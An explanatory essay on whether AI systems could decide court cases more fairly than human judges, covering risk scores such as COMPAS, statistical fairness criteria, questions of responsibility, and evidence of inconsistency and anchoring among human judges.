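# Could AI Judge More Fairly Than Human Courts, and Should People Stay Responsible for Judgments Even If It Could?

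## What would it mean for an AI system to decide a court case?

To adjudicate a case, a court or tribunal finds the facts of a dispute or criminal charge, applies the law to them and issues an outcome that binds the people involved. This work is slow and expensive, and different judges can reach different results in similar cases. People have tried to give parts of it to computers since at least the early 1970s, according to *Superintelligence and Law* (2026). Language models are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, and they can read case papers and write reasoned answers. They now interpret contracts, search statutes and carry out some of the tasks of judging. Vos (2026), the head of civil justice in England and Wales, reported in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* that judges in China, Brazil and Argentina already use AI extensively.

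In the strict sense, automated adjudication means that a system's output takes effect without a person having decided the case. When the system scores, summarises, recommends or drafts and a person makes the decision, the usual term is decision support. European Union law makes much the same distinction. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) explains that under the AI Act, AI may support a judge, but a human being must make the final decision.

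### A deposit and a jail cell

Two invented cases show how much the kind of decision can matter. In the first, a tenant in England moves out of her flat and asks for her £900 deposit back. The landlord wants to keep all of it because of a stained carpet, but she says the stain was there when she arrived. According to Shelter's *Disputes about return of tenancy deposits from protection schemes*, they can go either to the courts or to the dispute service of the scheme that protects the deposit. The scheme's service is free. Both sides must agree to use it, both send in evidence, and the decision is final, according to the government's guidance, *Tenancy deposit protection*. The deposit counts as the tenant's money, so the landlord must prove his claim to it. An adjudicator may leave fraud allegations and very complex disputes to a court, according to mydeposits' *Deposits, resolution and damages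 guide*. Most such cases are routine. Bastin (2025), writing for another scheme, counted tens of thousands of disputes a year for that scheme's adjudicators alone.

In the second case, a 23-year-old man faces a robbery charge in an American federal court, and the prosecutor asks the judge to jail him until the trial. He has a job and lives with his mother, but he missed a court date last year. The governing statute, printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* (2024), requires detention if the judge finds, after a hearing, that no condition or combination of conditions will reasonably assure his return to court and other people's safety. If the judge finds him too dangerous to release, "clear and convincing evidence" must support the facts behind that finding. He has a right to a lawyer, to testify and to cross-examine witnesses who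 appear, and an order to detain him must contain written findings and reasons.

The stakes are higher for the defendant. A later payment of £900 undoes most of the harm of a wrong deposit decision, but nothing can give him back his weeks in jail. The judge also has more discretion than the adjudicator. The adjudicator mainly decides whether the landlord has proved damage and what the damage is worth. The judge has to consider the offence, the weight of the evidence, the man's character, family ties, employment, criminal record and several other matters, and the statute assigns no weights to them.

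The cases also differ in how freely the parties could consent. Vos expects courts to use machine decisions at first only where the parties agree, and he argues that citizens should give up a human decision only with fully informed consent and after legislation. A landlord and a tenant could give that consent, although a tenant who needs the £900 for her next flat may not feel very free to refuse the faster route. The defendant is in custody and his opponent is the state, so any agreement from him would count for much less.

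Neither case involves punishment. In the deposit case, the state only enforces the outcome of a dispute between two private people. In the detention case, it locks up a man for what he might do, while the law still presumes him innocent. Coercion based on a prediction may need a different justification from a sentence, which responds to something the court has found that a person did.

### The steps of a decision, and what machines can do with them

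Both decisions involve the same steps. The decider finds the facts (was the stain there at the start of the tenancy?), chooses the rule that governs them, and applies it. Applying the rule can be hard even when nobody disputes the facts, since a faint mark after four years might be damage or ordinary wear. Many rules also leave the decider discretion to choose among several outcomes that the law permits. The judge in the robbery case might think that a curfew, regular reporting to an agency, or supervision by a relative is enough. Finally, the decider gives reasons, and somebody enforces the result.

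The oldest kind of legal AI consists of rules that programmers write by hand. In the classic example, *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) translated a large part of a British citizenship statute into rules that a computer could execute. Under one rule, a person is a British citizen if they were born in the United Kingdom, on or after the date the act came into force, to a parent who was a British citizen on the day of the birth. To check whether someone is a citizen, the program works backwards from that conclusion to each condition and prompts the user for any missing facts. It can also list the rules it used. The programmers got the rules right by trial and error. For example, they found that they had to change "parent" to "parent on a given date" in every rule that used the word, because the act allows a later marriage to make a child legitimate,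 which affects who counts as the father.

The program could not settle vague terms. When the act required good character, its answer took the form "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." Sergot and colleagues acknowledged that they had applied rules mechanically and had not tried to simulate legal reasoning in general. A similar program could calculate the tenant's refund instantly once somebody entered whether the stain was ordinary wear, but that is what the parties disagree about.

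A risk score is a statistical estimate, computed from recorded facts, of how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court. Some American states and localities use a simple one called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). *How the PSA Works*, a guide from APPR, an initiative that supports the tool's use, lists nine factors, including age at arrest, pending charges, past convictions and missed court dates. Each factor adds points, and the totals are converted into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a flag for violence. APPR reports that researchers chose the factors using a collection of 1.5 million cases, only about half of which were usable. In the rest, the person had been in detention or the data were incomplete.

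Such a score does part of one step by supplying a forecast that bears on the judge's finding about risk. In the robbery case, the missed court date would add points to the man's PSA score whether he had overslept or been in hospital, and his job and his mother would not affect it. Local officials write a policy that matches scores to release conditions, and APPR stresses that the tool does not replace the judge's discretion. Somebody still has to decide how much risk is too much, and *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on these tools, calls that choice normative rather than empirical. If a court followed the policy automatically, the people who wrote it would have exercised discretion in advance for every defendant.

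Language models differ from both because they take in ordinary text. A model can read the tenant's emails and the check-in inventory, suggest which rule applies, argue that the stain is ordinary wear and write all this up as a judgment, but it may not do these steps well. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes a test in which several models sat the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Their factual correctness averaged 72%, while the accuracy of their legal reasoning stayed below 40%, and the judges who read the answers found basic errors of legal logic. These percentages may not apply to models released after 2025, but the gap between them is a warning that a fluent judgment with mostly correct facts can still be legally unsound.

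| Step | Hand-written rules | Risk score | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | The user supplies them | Forecasts a future event from records | Reads and compares the evidence in the file |
| Choosing the rule | Programmers choose it beforehand | Outside its scope | Can propose one |
| Applying the rule | Reliable where the terms are exact | Outside its scope; a local policy does this | Can do it, with uneven accuracy |
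| Exercising discretion | Outside its scope | Policy-makers do it beforehand | Can pick an outcome and argue for it |
| Giving reasons | Lists the rules used | Shows the points for each factor | Writes an argued judgment |
| Enforcing | Only if linked to payment or custody | Only if linked to payment or custody | Only if linked to payment or custody |

The last row matters because some decisions need people to carry them out. A deposit scheme that holds the money could let software release it as soon as a decision is issued, but detaining someone involves officers putting that person in a cell.

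### Advising, drafting and deciding

Any of these systems might advise a judge, draft a judgment for a judge to sign, or decide the case itself. Research on risk scores gives good reason not to treat success in one of these roles as evidence that a system is ready for a role with more authority. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate the questions of how well a score predicts, whether it predicts better than judges do, and what happens to decisions once judges see it. They point out that answering one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, a score can predict better than judges do but have no effect on their decisions because they disregard it.

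The first randomised field trial of a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received PSA recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their rates of error about reoffending, in either direction, did not differ significantly from those of the control group. This is a disappointing result for the score as an aid to judges, but it is little evidence of how well the score would decide cases by itself, because an automated system would also have followed the recommendations in the 30% of cases where the judges did not.

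A judge and a score also use different information. A judge can notice remorse, or a gang tattoo, that no record contains, but can also be swayed by tiredness or by a defendant's manner. While a judge makes the decision, he or she may make up for information missing from the score. If the system decides alone, that correction is lost, but so is the effect of the judge's tiredness. Which effect is larger has to be measured for each system in the role it will have.

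Drafting raises the same difficulty. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* estimates that supervised models make preliminary analysis and drafting 30 to 40% more efficient, but finds the same sort of model unfit to adjudicate. These findings are consistent because a draft with a serious mistake can still save time if a competent reader catches the mistake. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) sketches a system that learns from past cases and checks whether a judgment is a plausible result, and describes letting the model judge cases itself as the "obvious final stage". That may be a short step technically, but a model that decides one case in ten wrongly produces bad judgments itself, whereas a checker that misses one bad judgment in ten still catches the other nine.

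### Two questions

Vos (2025), in *Innovations in the Housing Sector*, said he was sure that machines could decide many property disputes, but left for future discussion whether society would want a machine to decide if people may stay in their homes. The empirical question of whether a machine's decisions are fairer than those of human judges is separate from the moral question of who should be responsible for the decisions.

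The empirical question alone is difficult, and it is harder for some cases than for others. If the court releases the robbery defendant, it will learn whether he comes back, but if it jails him, nobody finds out what he would have done. In the deposit case, no later event shows whether the adjudicator was right, so a comparison has to rely on what other lawyers think of the decision or on whether similar cases get similar results.

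Suppose the evidence did favour the machine, and that judges in some city needlessly jail 80 of every 1,000 defendants while a machine would needlessly jail 50 (the figures are invented). Sparing thirty people needless jail is a strong reason to use the machine. But each of the remaining fifty can still ask why he is in jail and who is going to justify it to him. The machine's lower error rate describes the thousand defendants as a group, so it doesn't give a reason for holding this man or establish who owes him one. Conversely, a careless judge with a terrible record is still fully responsible for it.

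The two answers affect each other. If only a human decision can keep a human being responsible, then keeping someone responsible means leaving the thirty extra people in jail. Anyone who insists on human responsibility has to explain why it justifies that harm or find an arrangement that avoids it. In a dispute over a £900 deposit, insisting on a human decision does less harm, though keeping a human responsible may also matter less.

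### What "responsible" can mean

The moral question is easy to confuse because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated them with a drunken sea captain who lost his ship, a story retold in *Responsibility in the Thought of F.A. Hayek*. The captain is responsible in some senses and irresponsible in others. Vincent's *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* distinguishes six concepts and traces several common disputes to confusion among them. Five plain senses are enough for most questions about courts.

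The least demanding sense of responsibility is having caused something. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) counts anything as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. The prosecutor's request, the judge's order, a mistaken entry in a police file and a risk score may all have caused the same detention. A duty, by contrast, comes with a role. The judge has to hold the hearing and write the reasons whatever happens afterwards. On Porter and colleagues' account, an AI system can have tasks but no duties, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act differently.

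Answerability means being the one who can properly be asked to justify a decision and who owes a reply. It does not imply fault, since even a judge who decided well owes the defendant reasons. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds in Hart the old idea that answerability depends on the capacities to grasp the considerations that bear on an action and to direct one's own behaviour. Whether any machine has these capacities is disputed. The framework of Porter and colleagues mostly leaves aside whom a person is responsible to, which may be the most important question for a prisoner.

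Causing harm isn't enough to make someone deserve blame. A judge who relied with proper care on the mistaken police file caused a wrongful detention but may deserve no blame for it. A person can also have to pay for harm without having caused it or deserving blame. *What's my role?* (2024) notes that the law can hold someone vicariously responsible who contributed nothing to the harm, as when an employer pays for an employee's negligence.

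Ordinary people don't seem to share the philosophers' view. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of AI-assisted bail decisions, participants assigned tasks, authority and obligations more to humans than to AI systems, but assigned cause, blame and the duty to compensate about equally to both. This is evidence only of people's attitudes, and a program they blame may still be incapable of deserving blame or paying compensation. If software wrongly refused the tenant her £900, the scheme could pay her and she would have little left to complain about. The defendant might get compensation from the county, an apology from the vendor and a corrected file from the police, but still not meet anyone who could tell him why he in particular had to be locked up.

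## What does it mean for one judge to be fairer than another?

"Fairer" can mean that a judge's decisions are more often correct under the law, more consistent across similar cases, less biased against particular groups, or more attentive to the individual, or that the judge follows a fairer procedure. A judge can do well by one of these standards and badly by another, so anyone comparing a machine with a human judge first has to choose what to measure.

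### Five senses of "fairer"

A decision is correct under the law if it applies the right rule to the true facts. In the deposit case, the tenant should get back whatever part of the £900 the law entitles her to. Correctness is harder to determine in the detention case, because a judge can assess the man's risk well and still be unlucky. If the police arrest him a month after his release, that doesn't prove the judge made a legal error. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman makes a similar point about risk scores in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025). A tool that gives ten people a 70% chance of reoffending may be accurate if seven of them reoffend, even though the other three do not.

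Consistency means that similar cases get similar results. Noise is unwanted variation in those results, whereas bias is systematic error in one direction. An adjudicator who sometimes awards landlords £100 too much and sometimes £100 too little is noisy. One who always awards them £100 too much is consistent but biased. An adjudicator who makes that mistake only when the tenant has a foreign name has a group bias.

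A decider attends to the individual by considering facts that set this person apart from others with the same record. The robbery defendant's missed court date should count less against him if he was in hospital that day. Procedural fairness concerns how the decider reached the result: whether both sides could speak, and whether the decider was impartial and gave reasons.

Hellman borrows a distinction from the philosopher Joel Feinberg that helps sort these senses. Sometimes we can work out what a person is due without looking at anyone else, and sometimes only by comparison. Inconsistency and group bias are comparative complaints, and a single case file usually won't reveal them. The tenant can complain that the adjudicator misread her lease, or never let her reply, even if hers is the only dispute he ever decides. Statistics about thousands of decisions are therefore good evidence of some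 kinds of unfairness but may miss others entirely.

Improving a decider in one respect can make it worse in another. Suppose the deposit scheme sets a fixed charge of £150 for any carpet stain the tenant caused. Two adjudicators can no longer put different values on the same stain, but a tenant who stains a worn ten-year-old carpet pays too much and a landlord with a new wool one gets too little. Fair procedure can also conflict with correctness. If the landlord sends in a dated photograph too late for the tenant to answer it, an adjudicator who disregards it treats the tenant fairly but may reach the wrong result.

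In the detention case, a judge who asks about the missed court date learns about the hospital and makes a better decision. Another defendant has the same record and excuse, but a hurried lawyer who never mentions the excuse. The judge's attention to individuals has made the first decision more correct, but the two decisions are inconsistent. Freedom to consider anything relevant also gives a prejudiced judge more ways to act on that prejudice.

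Ignoring group membership doesn't always help either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research showing that tools that give a man and a woman with identical records the same score can overstate the woman's risk of reoffending. But people sometimes think it fair to ignore real differences in risk. Hellman's example, from the legal theorist Frederick Schauer, is airport security, which scans everyone's bag although some passengers are far less likely than others to carry a weapon.

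### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about group bias in risk scores began in 2016, when the American news website ProPublica investigated a commercial risk score called COMPAS. The company Northpointe built COMPAS from a questionnaire on topics including past arrests, employment, housing and drug use. The questionnaire has no question about race. COMPAS rates people from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labelled scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

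As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, reporters used a public records request to get the scores of people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. The county used the scores mainly for decisions about release before trial. The reporters matched names and birth dates to court and jail records to see who had a new arrest within two years. They left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court, and they counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk". Their tables for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants gave these results:

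| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those with no new arrest, share labelled higher risk (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Of those with a new arrest, share labelled low risk (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Of those labelled higher risk, share with a new arrest (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two middle rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk.

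Northpointe pointed to the bottom row, where a higher-risk label was about equally predictive for both groups, a property called predictive parity. Other researchers defended COMPAS on the basis of calibration, which means that people with the same score, from 1 to 10, reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. Predictive parity is a related property, but it combines everyone above a cutoff. Chouldechova (2017) explained in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a score can have one property without the other, because the members of one group who are above the cutoff may be further above it than the members of the other. She found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race and satisfied predictive parity at the cutoffs in dispute.

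When ProPublica's reporters counted only high scores as higher risk, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk. The disparity therefore did not depend on counting medium scores as well, which some critics thought set the cutoff too low. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a more serious problem, an error in how the reporters had built their data set that raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also distorted the predictive values, but it had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held.

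### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that four quantities must always fit together. The first is *p*, the base rate, which is the share of a group that reoffends. PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag, so 1 − FNR is the share it catches. FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flags. Then:

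**FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)**

This follows from counting people. In a group of N, pN people reoffend, and the score correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the number of correct flags by that fraction gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing that by the number who do not reoffend, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate.

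Suppose two groups have different base rates but the same PPV. Then p/(1 − p) differs between them but the middle term is the same, so the groups cannot have both the same false negative rate and the same false positive rate. The only exceptions are extreme cases, such as a score whose flags are never wrong.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Two groups each have 1,000 members, and half of the first group would reoffend but only a fifth of the second. In each group, the score flags 60% of the people who would reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags would reoffend.

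| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Would not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 300/500 = 60% | 120/200 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 80/800 = 10% |

The score flags harmless members of the first group at four times the rate of harmless members of the second, even though it identifies the same share of reoffenders in both groups and its flags are equally reliable.

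Every way of closing this gap has a drawback. Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 10% means wrongly flagging no more than 50 people in that group. If 60% of flags must still be correct, the score can flag only 75 of the group's 500 reoffenders and must miss the other 425. It could still flag 300 of them only if it used better information about the first group, and then 86% of that group's flags would be correct, compared with 60% in the second. Raising the second group's false positive rate to 40% would also close the gap, but it would flag another 240 people who would not reoffend and help nobody in the first group.

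The identity also reproduces ProPublica's figures. For Black defendants the three terms are 1.059, 0.588 and 0.720, which multiply to 45%, and for white defendants they are 0.649, 0.691 and 0.523, which multiply to 23%. The difference in base rates made some gap unavoidable, but it doesn't explain all of it, so the mathematics is only a partial defence of the figures. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones. Had each group's predictive value stayed the same and the catch rates been equal, the Black false positive rate would have been about 1.4 times the white one, instead of 1.9 times. Northpointe could not simply have chosen that result, because changing whom COMPAS flags would also change the predictive values.

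Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about three conditions on the scores themselves, with no cutoff. First, the probabilities should be accurate within each group, so that, for example, about 30% of the people given a 30% chance of reoffending do reoffend. Second, the average score of people who will reoffend should be the same in both groups. Third, the average score of people who will not reoffend should also be the same in both groups. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. It can come close to meeting them only if it predicts almost perfectly or the base rates are almost equal.

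Neither proof depends on a computer, and Kleinberg and colleagues state that their result covers human decision-makers. If a judge jails 500 people from the first group and 200 from the second, and is right about 60% of them each time, then the judge has wrongly jailed 40% of the harmless people in the first group and 10% in the second. COMPAS attracted the criticism partly because it left a numerical record that reporters could check, whereas judges don't write down probabilities. So unequal false positive rates in a score are no evidence that the judge it might replace has equal ones. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* raises the further question of whether people should revise their views about other decisions to match their views about fair algorithms. It would be odd to excuse unequal error rates in a program as harmless arithmetic but condemn a judge for the same rates, or the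 reverse.

### Which measure matters morally

Both sides can appeal to the principle that like cases deserve like treatment, as Hellman points out, so it does not settle the dispute. If "like" people are those who will behave the same way, two people who will stay out of trouble should have the same chance of a low score, which supports ProPublica. If they are people with the same score, they should be equally likely to reoffend, which supports Northpointe. A judge can only act on the second kind of likeness, since nobody yet knows how the defendant will behave. But a defendant who is jailed because of a high score, and who would have stayed out of trouble, has reason to care about the first.

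Hedden (2021) gives the most developed defence of calibration in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. He examined eleven statistical criteria and argued that only calibration within groups could be necessary for fairness. In his example, each person gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. A forecaster reports the chance on each label as the score and predicts heads if it is above one half. In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, 10 people have coins with a 60% chance and 10 have coins with a 40% chance.

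If the coins land exactly in proportion to their labels, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. Yet the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the false negative rates are 10% and 40%. Predictions of heads come true 75% of the time in room A and 60% in room B. These rates differ because more people in room B have coins close to fifty-fifty, which are harder to predict. The forecaster ignores the rooms and uses the best evidence available, so Hedden concludes that it cannot be unfair to anyone for being in room B, and that fairness therefore does not require equal error rates. The example does not support Northpointe either, because predictive parity also fails. Calibration still holds, and Hedden gives it some independent support. If a score of 0.6 corresponded to different probabilities for different groups, users would have to interpret it differently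 for each group.

But calibration alone is a weak guarantee of fairness. In the example of the two groups of 1,000, a score could give every member of the first group 50% and every member of the second 20%, and it would be perfectly calibrated within each group. A court that jailed everyone above 40% would jail the whole first group and nobody in the second. Hedden accepts that calibration is probably not enough, and suggests that fairness may also require a score to be blind to protected characteristics and to stand-ins for them. But the two requirements can conflict, and he writes that he would then be inclined to give up blindness. In a courtroom, two men with the same record could then get different scores because of their race, which many people would say a fair system must avoid.

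Another objection is that calibration doesn't achieve what its defenders want. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that because every person belongs to many groups, a score calibrated for one pair of groups need not have a consistent meaning for the people it describes. The Broward data contain an example that neither side of the dispute emphasized. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race, but ProPublica found that 47.5% of women with high scores reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with high scores. The meaning of a Black woman's "high" score therefore depended on whether the judge thought of her as Black or as a woman. According to Hellman's summary of the argument, only a perfectly accurate score could be calibrated for every group to which people belong. Requiring calibration for so many groups may be too demanding, but the argument weakens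 the claim that calibration guarantees equal treatment.

Critics also doubt that coins are a good model of people. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply to Hedden that she wrote with three colleagues. They argue that predictions of morally different types need different fairness constraints. Hedden concedes that his rooms have no history of oppression and don't affect how the coins land, whereas race has such a history and affects people's circumstances. He thinks this doesn't harm his argument, because a single case of a fair forecaster with unequal error rates is enough to show that equal error rates aren't always necessary for fairness. That is logically correct, but it leaves open whether equal error rates, or something close to them, are necessary for groups that have suffered injustice. The philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone, whom Hellman discusses, argue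 that it can be unfair to use a model that works less well for a disadvantaged group if its makers could improve it without unreasonably burdening others.

The outcome a score predicts may also be biased. ProPublica and Northpointe both counted arrests, which depend on the police as well as the person. If officers patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, two people who commit the same offences will have different chances of a new arrest, and a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests while overstating how much one group offends. The base rates of 51% and 39% are arrest rates. Hellman reports that some scholars would count only arrests for violent crime, which they think depend less on policing.

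Hellman's position lies between the two camps. Every cutoff reflects a judgment about how much worse it is to jail a harmless person than to release a dangerous one, and fairness requires the same judgment for Black and white defendants. If the ratio of false positives to false negatives differs between groups, that suggests someone may have weighed the errors differently, but it does not prove it, because different base rates also change the ratio.

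How a court uses the score matters at least as much as the score itself. Hedden limits his thesis to predictions and allows that a decision based on a fair prediction can be unfair. If the robbery defendant's high score led to an offer of job training instead of detention, a higher false positive rate in his group would mean that more people got help they didn't strictly need, and few of them would object. But a false positive in a detention hearing keeps a harmless person locked up for weeks, so it matters how false positives are distributed there, even if Hedden is right that an unequal distribution doesn't make the score unfair. A comparison between a judge and a machine should therefore report calibration, both error rates and the base rates for each group, with the same figures for the judge as far as they can be estimated.

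### Accuracy without an answer key

All these measures assume that somebody eventually learns who reoffended. Most legal decisions, like the one about the deposit, have no later outcome to check them against. In *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, Hasday (2025) describes three ways someone could show that a machine decides such cases more accurately than a person: everyone concerned might accept that it does, it might do better on a specified measure, or it might use a process that people have reason to trust.

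His example of general acceptance comes from baseball. When he wrote, the top tier of the minor leagues was using a radar system to call balls and strikes, with a strike zone adjusted to each batter's height. Human umpires get about 8% of these calls wrong. Even people who want to keep human umpires concede that the machine is more accurate, and Major League Baseball uses it to grade them.

Hasday thinks it is a mistake to explain this by saying that baseball has clear rules and law does not, because the strike zone has always been controversial. The written rule describes a three-dimensional space above home plate, so a pitch that only clips the bottom of its front edge or the top of its back edge is arguably a strike. Human umpires usually call it a ball, as players and fans expect. Radar can locate the ball to within a fraction of an inch, but somebody still has to decide whether to apply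 the written zone or the customary one.

The tenant's case divides in the same way. A system that compared dated photographs might date the stain reliably enough for both sides to accept the answer. It could not get the same acceptance for a finding that a faint mark after four years is ordinary wear, because landlords and tenants disagree about where ordinary wear ends. If a trade body published a detailed standard, a machine could apply it very accurately, but tenants might then object to the standard.

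Where there is no general agreement, Hasday turns to comparing judges on a specified measure. Researchers have done this for bail, using what released defendants went on to do, but he argues that the method is hard to apply in any area of law, including bail. He proposes a different test that more areas could use, in which the machine and the lower-court judges decide the same cases and researchers see which more often matches the rulings of human appeal judges. An advantage of this test is that the legal system already treats its standard as authoritative. But the losing side chooses whether to appeal, so appealed cases are unlikely to be typical, and a machine that matched appeal judges would also reproduce any prejudice they share. The test would be little use for the tenant, since the deposit scheme's decisions are final.

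His third way relies on the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. If each of several judges is more likely than not to be right, and they make their mistakes independently, then the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. With three judges who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 78% of the time. Hasday argues that a machine that reliably reproduced the majority view of qualified judges would have the same advantage. But if judges are more often wrong than right, the majority is less likely to be right than a single judge. With three judges who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 35% of the time. The theorem also doesn't help if the judges all make the same mistake. The argument is therefore stronger for reducing random error than for removing a shared bias.

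### More accurate than whom?

Anyone who claims that a machine is more accurate also has to specify which human judges it is being compared with. Hasday cites the lawyer Adam Unikowsky's suggestion that law professors build a benchmark to test whether AI is as accurate as "the median human judge", at least in ordinary cases. That is a sensible standard for a court deciding how to handle thousands of cases, because most litigants can't choose their judge and many will get one who is no better than average.

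A machine may do better than the average judge and still do worse than the best one. To extend the invented figures for needless jailing, suppose the average judge needlessly jails 80 of every 1,000 defendants, the machine 50, and the best judge in the city 40. Replacing every judge with the machine would help most defendants but harm those who would have had the best judge. She cannot hear every case, so her record is a fair objection to the machine only if the court could keep her on or teach her colleagues to decide as she does. A low rate of needless jailing is also not enough to identify the best judge, because a judge who jails almost nobody will needlessly jail very few people but may release many who go on to commit crimes.

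For some people, the realistic alternative to a machine judge is no hearing at all. Hasday observes that American civil procedure usually sacrifices accuracy only when a slight gain in it would cost disproportionately much, but that writers on robot judges have tended to ask whether machines are "accurate enough" that human judges aren't worth the expense. A tenant whose landlord refuses the free scheme, and who can't face going to court, would drop her claim. A machine that decides such claims less accurately than an adjudicator could still leave her better off, although her landlord may prefer that she never bring the claim. The robbery defendant is in the opposite position, because the statute allows a judge to detain him only after a hearing. Without one he should go home, so a machine that makes hearings cheap enough to hold for everyone could put more people like him in jail.

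## How consistent and unbiased are human judges?

Researchers can test whether judges agree without knowing the right answer to a case. They can give several judges the same file, or they can compare judges whose cases are randomly assigned. Once each judge has heard hundreds, random assignment gives them all roughly the same mix of strong and weak cases. If one judge then decides for the applicant far more often than a colleague in the same courthouse, the difference must come mostly from the judges.

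### How much depends on the judge

The best-known evidence comes from American immigration courts, which decide whether people who fear persecution at home may stay. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) analysed about 140,000 decisions by 225 judges between 2000 and 2004. Administrators had assigned the cases to even out workloads, without regard to their merits. The researchers compared judges in the same court on applicants from the same country, so that the cases would be more alike.

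| Court and applicants | Lowest judge's grant rate | Court average | Highest judge's grant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Albanians | 5% | 67% | 96% |
| Miami, Colombians | 5% | 30% | 88% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 36% | 81% |
| San Francisco, Indians | 3% | 52% | 84% |

Random differences in the cases each judge received cannot explain gaps this large. The two Los Angeles judges heard 117 and 118 Chinese applicants. If both had applied the court's average standard, their grant rates would usually have fallen within about nine percentage points of 36%.

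Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also found that 32% of judges in Los Angeles, Miami and New York had grant rates that differed from their court's average by more than half of that average. This figure is harder to interpret than the grant rates themselves, which are better evidence. In a court with an average of 23%, a judge who grants 35% of claims exceeds the threshold, but in a court with an average of 72%, no judge can grant enough claims to exceed it. The grant rates are two decades old, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2025 study that again found extreme variation among judges in such cases.

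The judge's background also made a difference. Female judges granted asylum 54% of the time and male judges 37%, according to *Asylum grant rates by judge's gender and previous work experience* (Pickens, 2019). Judges who had worked for the immigration authorities granted it less often. Applicants with a lawyer won 45.6% of the time and those without one 16.3%, but part of that gap may arise because lawyers choose stronger cases.

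Variation in sentencing looks smaller. American federal courts also assign most criminal cases at random, and *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) used this to compare judges' average sentences. In 1986 and 1987, the averages of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. But averages hide some of the disagreement. If one judge is severe with thieves and lenient with drug dealers, and another does the reverse, their averages may match even though each defendant's sentence depends heavily on which judge he gets.

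Giving many people the same case file avoids this problem. Uhl and Pickett (2025), in *Noise in judicial decision-making*, used a Polish exam in which early-career judges spend 390 minutes on a sentencing task that affects their careers. Earlier researchers had mostly used short invented cases, which busy judges may not read carefully. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, several hundred people sentenced the same offender: 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. For one theft, some would have dropped the case or imposed a fine equal to the price of six Big Macs, while others chose four months in prison.

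The candidates were new to the job, worked alone and never saw the defendant, so judges in a courtroom might agree more. But experience doesn't seem to eliminate disagreement. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) reports that when German researchers gave experienced judges the same shoplifting file, their decisions ranged from acquittal to 15 months in prison.

### Dice, earlier cases and lunch breaks

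Some of this variation may come from factors unrelated to the case. Psychologists have long known that people's estimates drift towards a number they have just considered, even an arbitrary one. Englich and two colleagues tested this "anchoring" effect on German lawyers in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006).

In one experiment, judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation and were told the number was random. Those who saw the higher number gave longer sentences. To remove any doubt about the randomness, the researchers had a separate group throw dice, which were loaded to give 3 or 9, and write down the result as the prosecutor's demand. People who threw a 9 chose about eight months on average and people who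 threw a 3 chose about five, according to InvestSMART's *Drop anchoring to improve returns*. InvestSMART describes the dice-throwers as experienced judges and prosecutors, but Englich makes clear that they were junior lawyers. Of these lawyers, 79% said the number was irrelevant to their decision.

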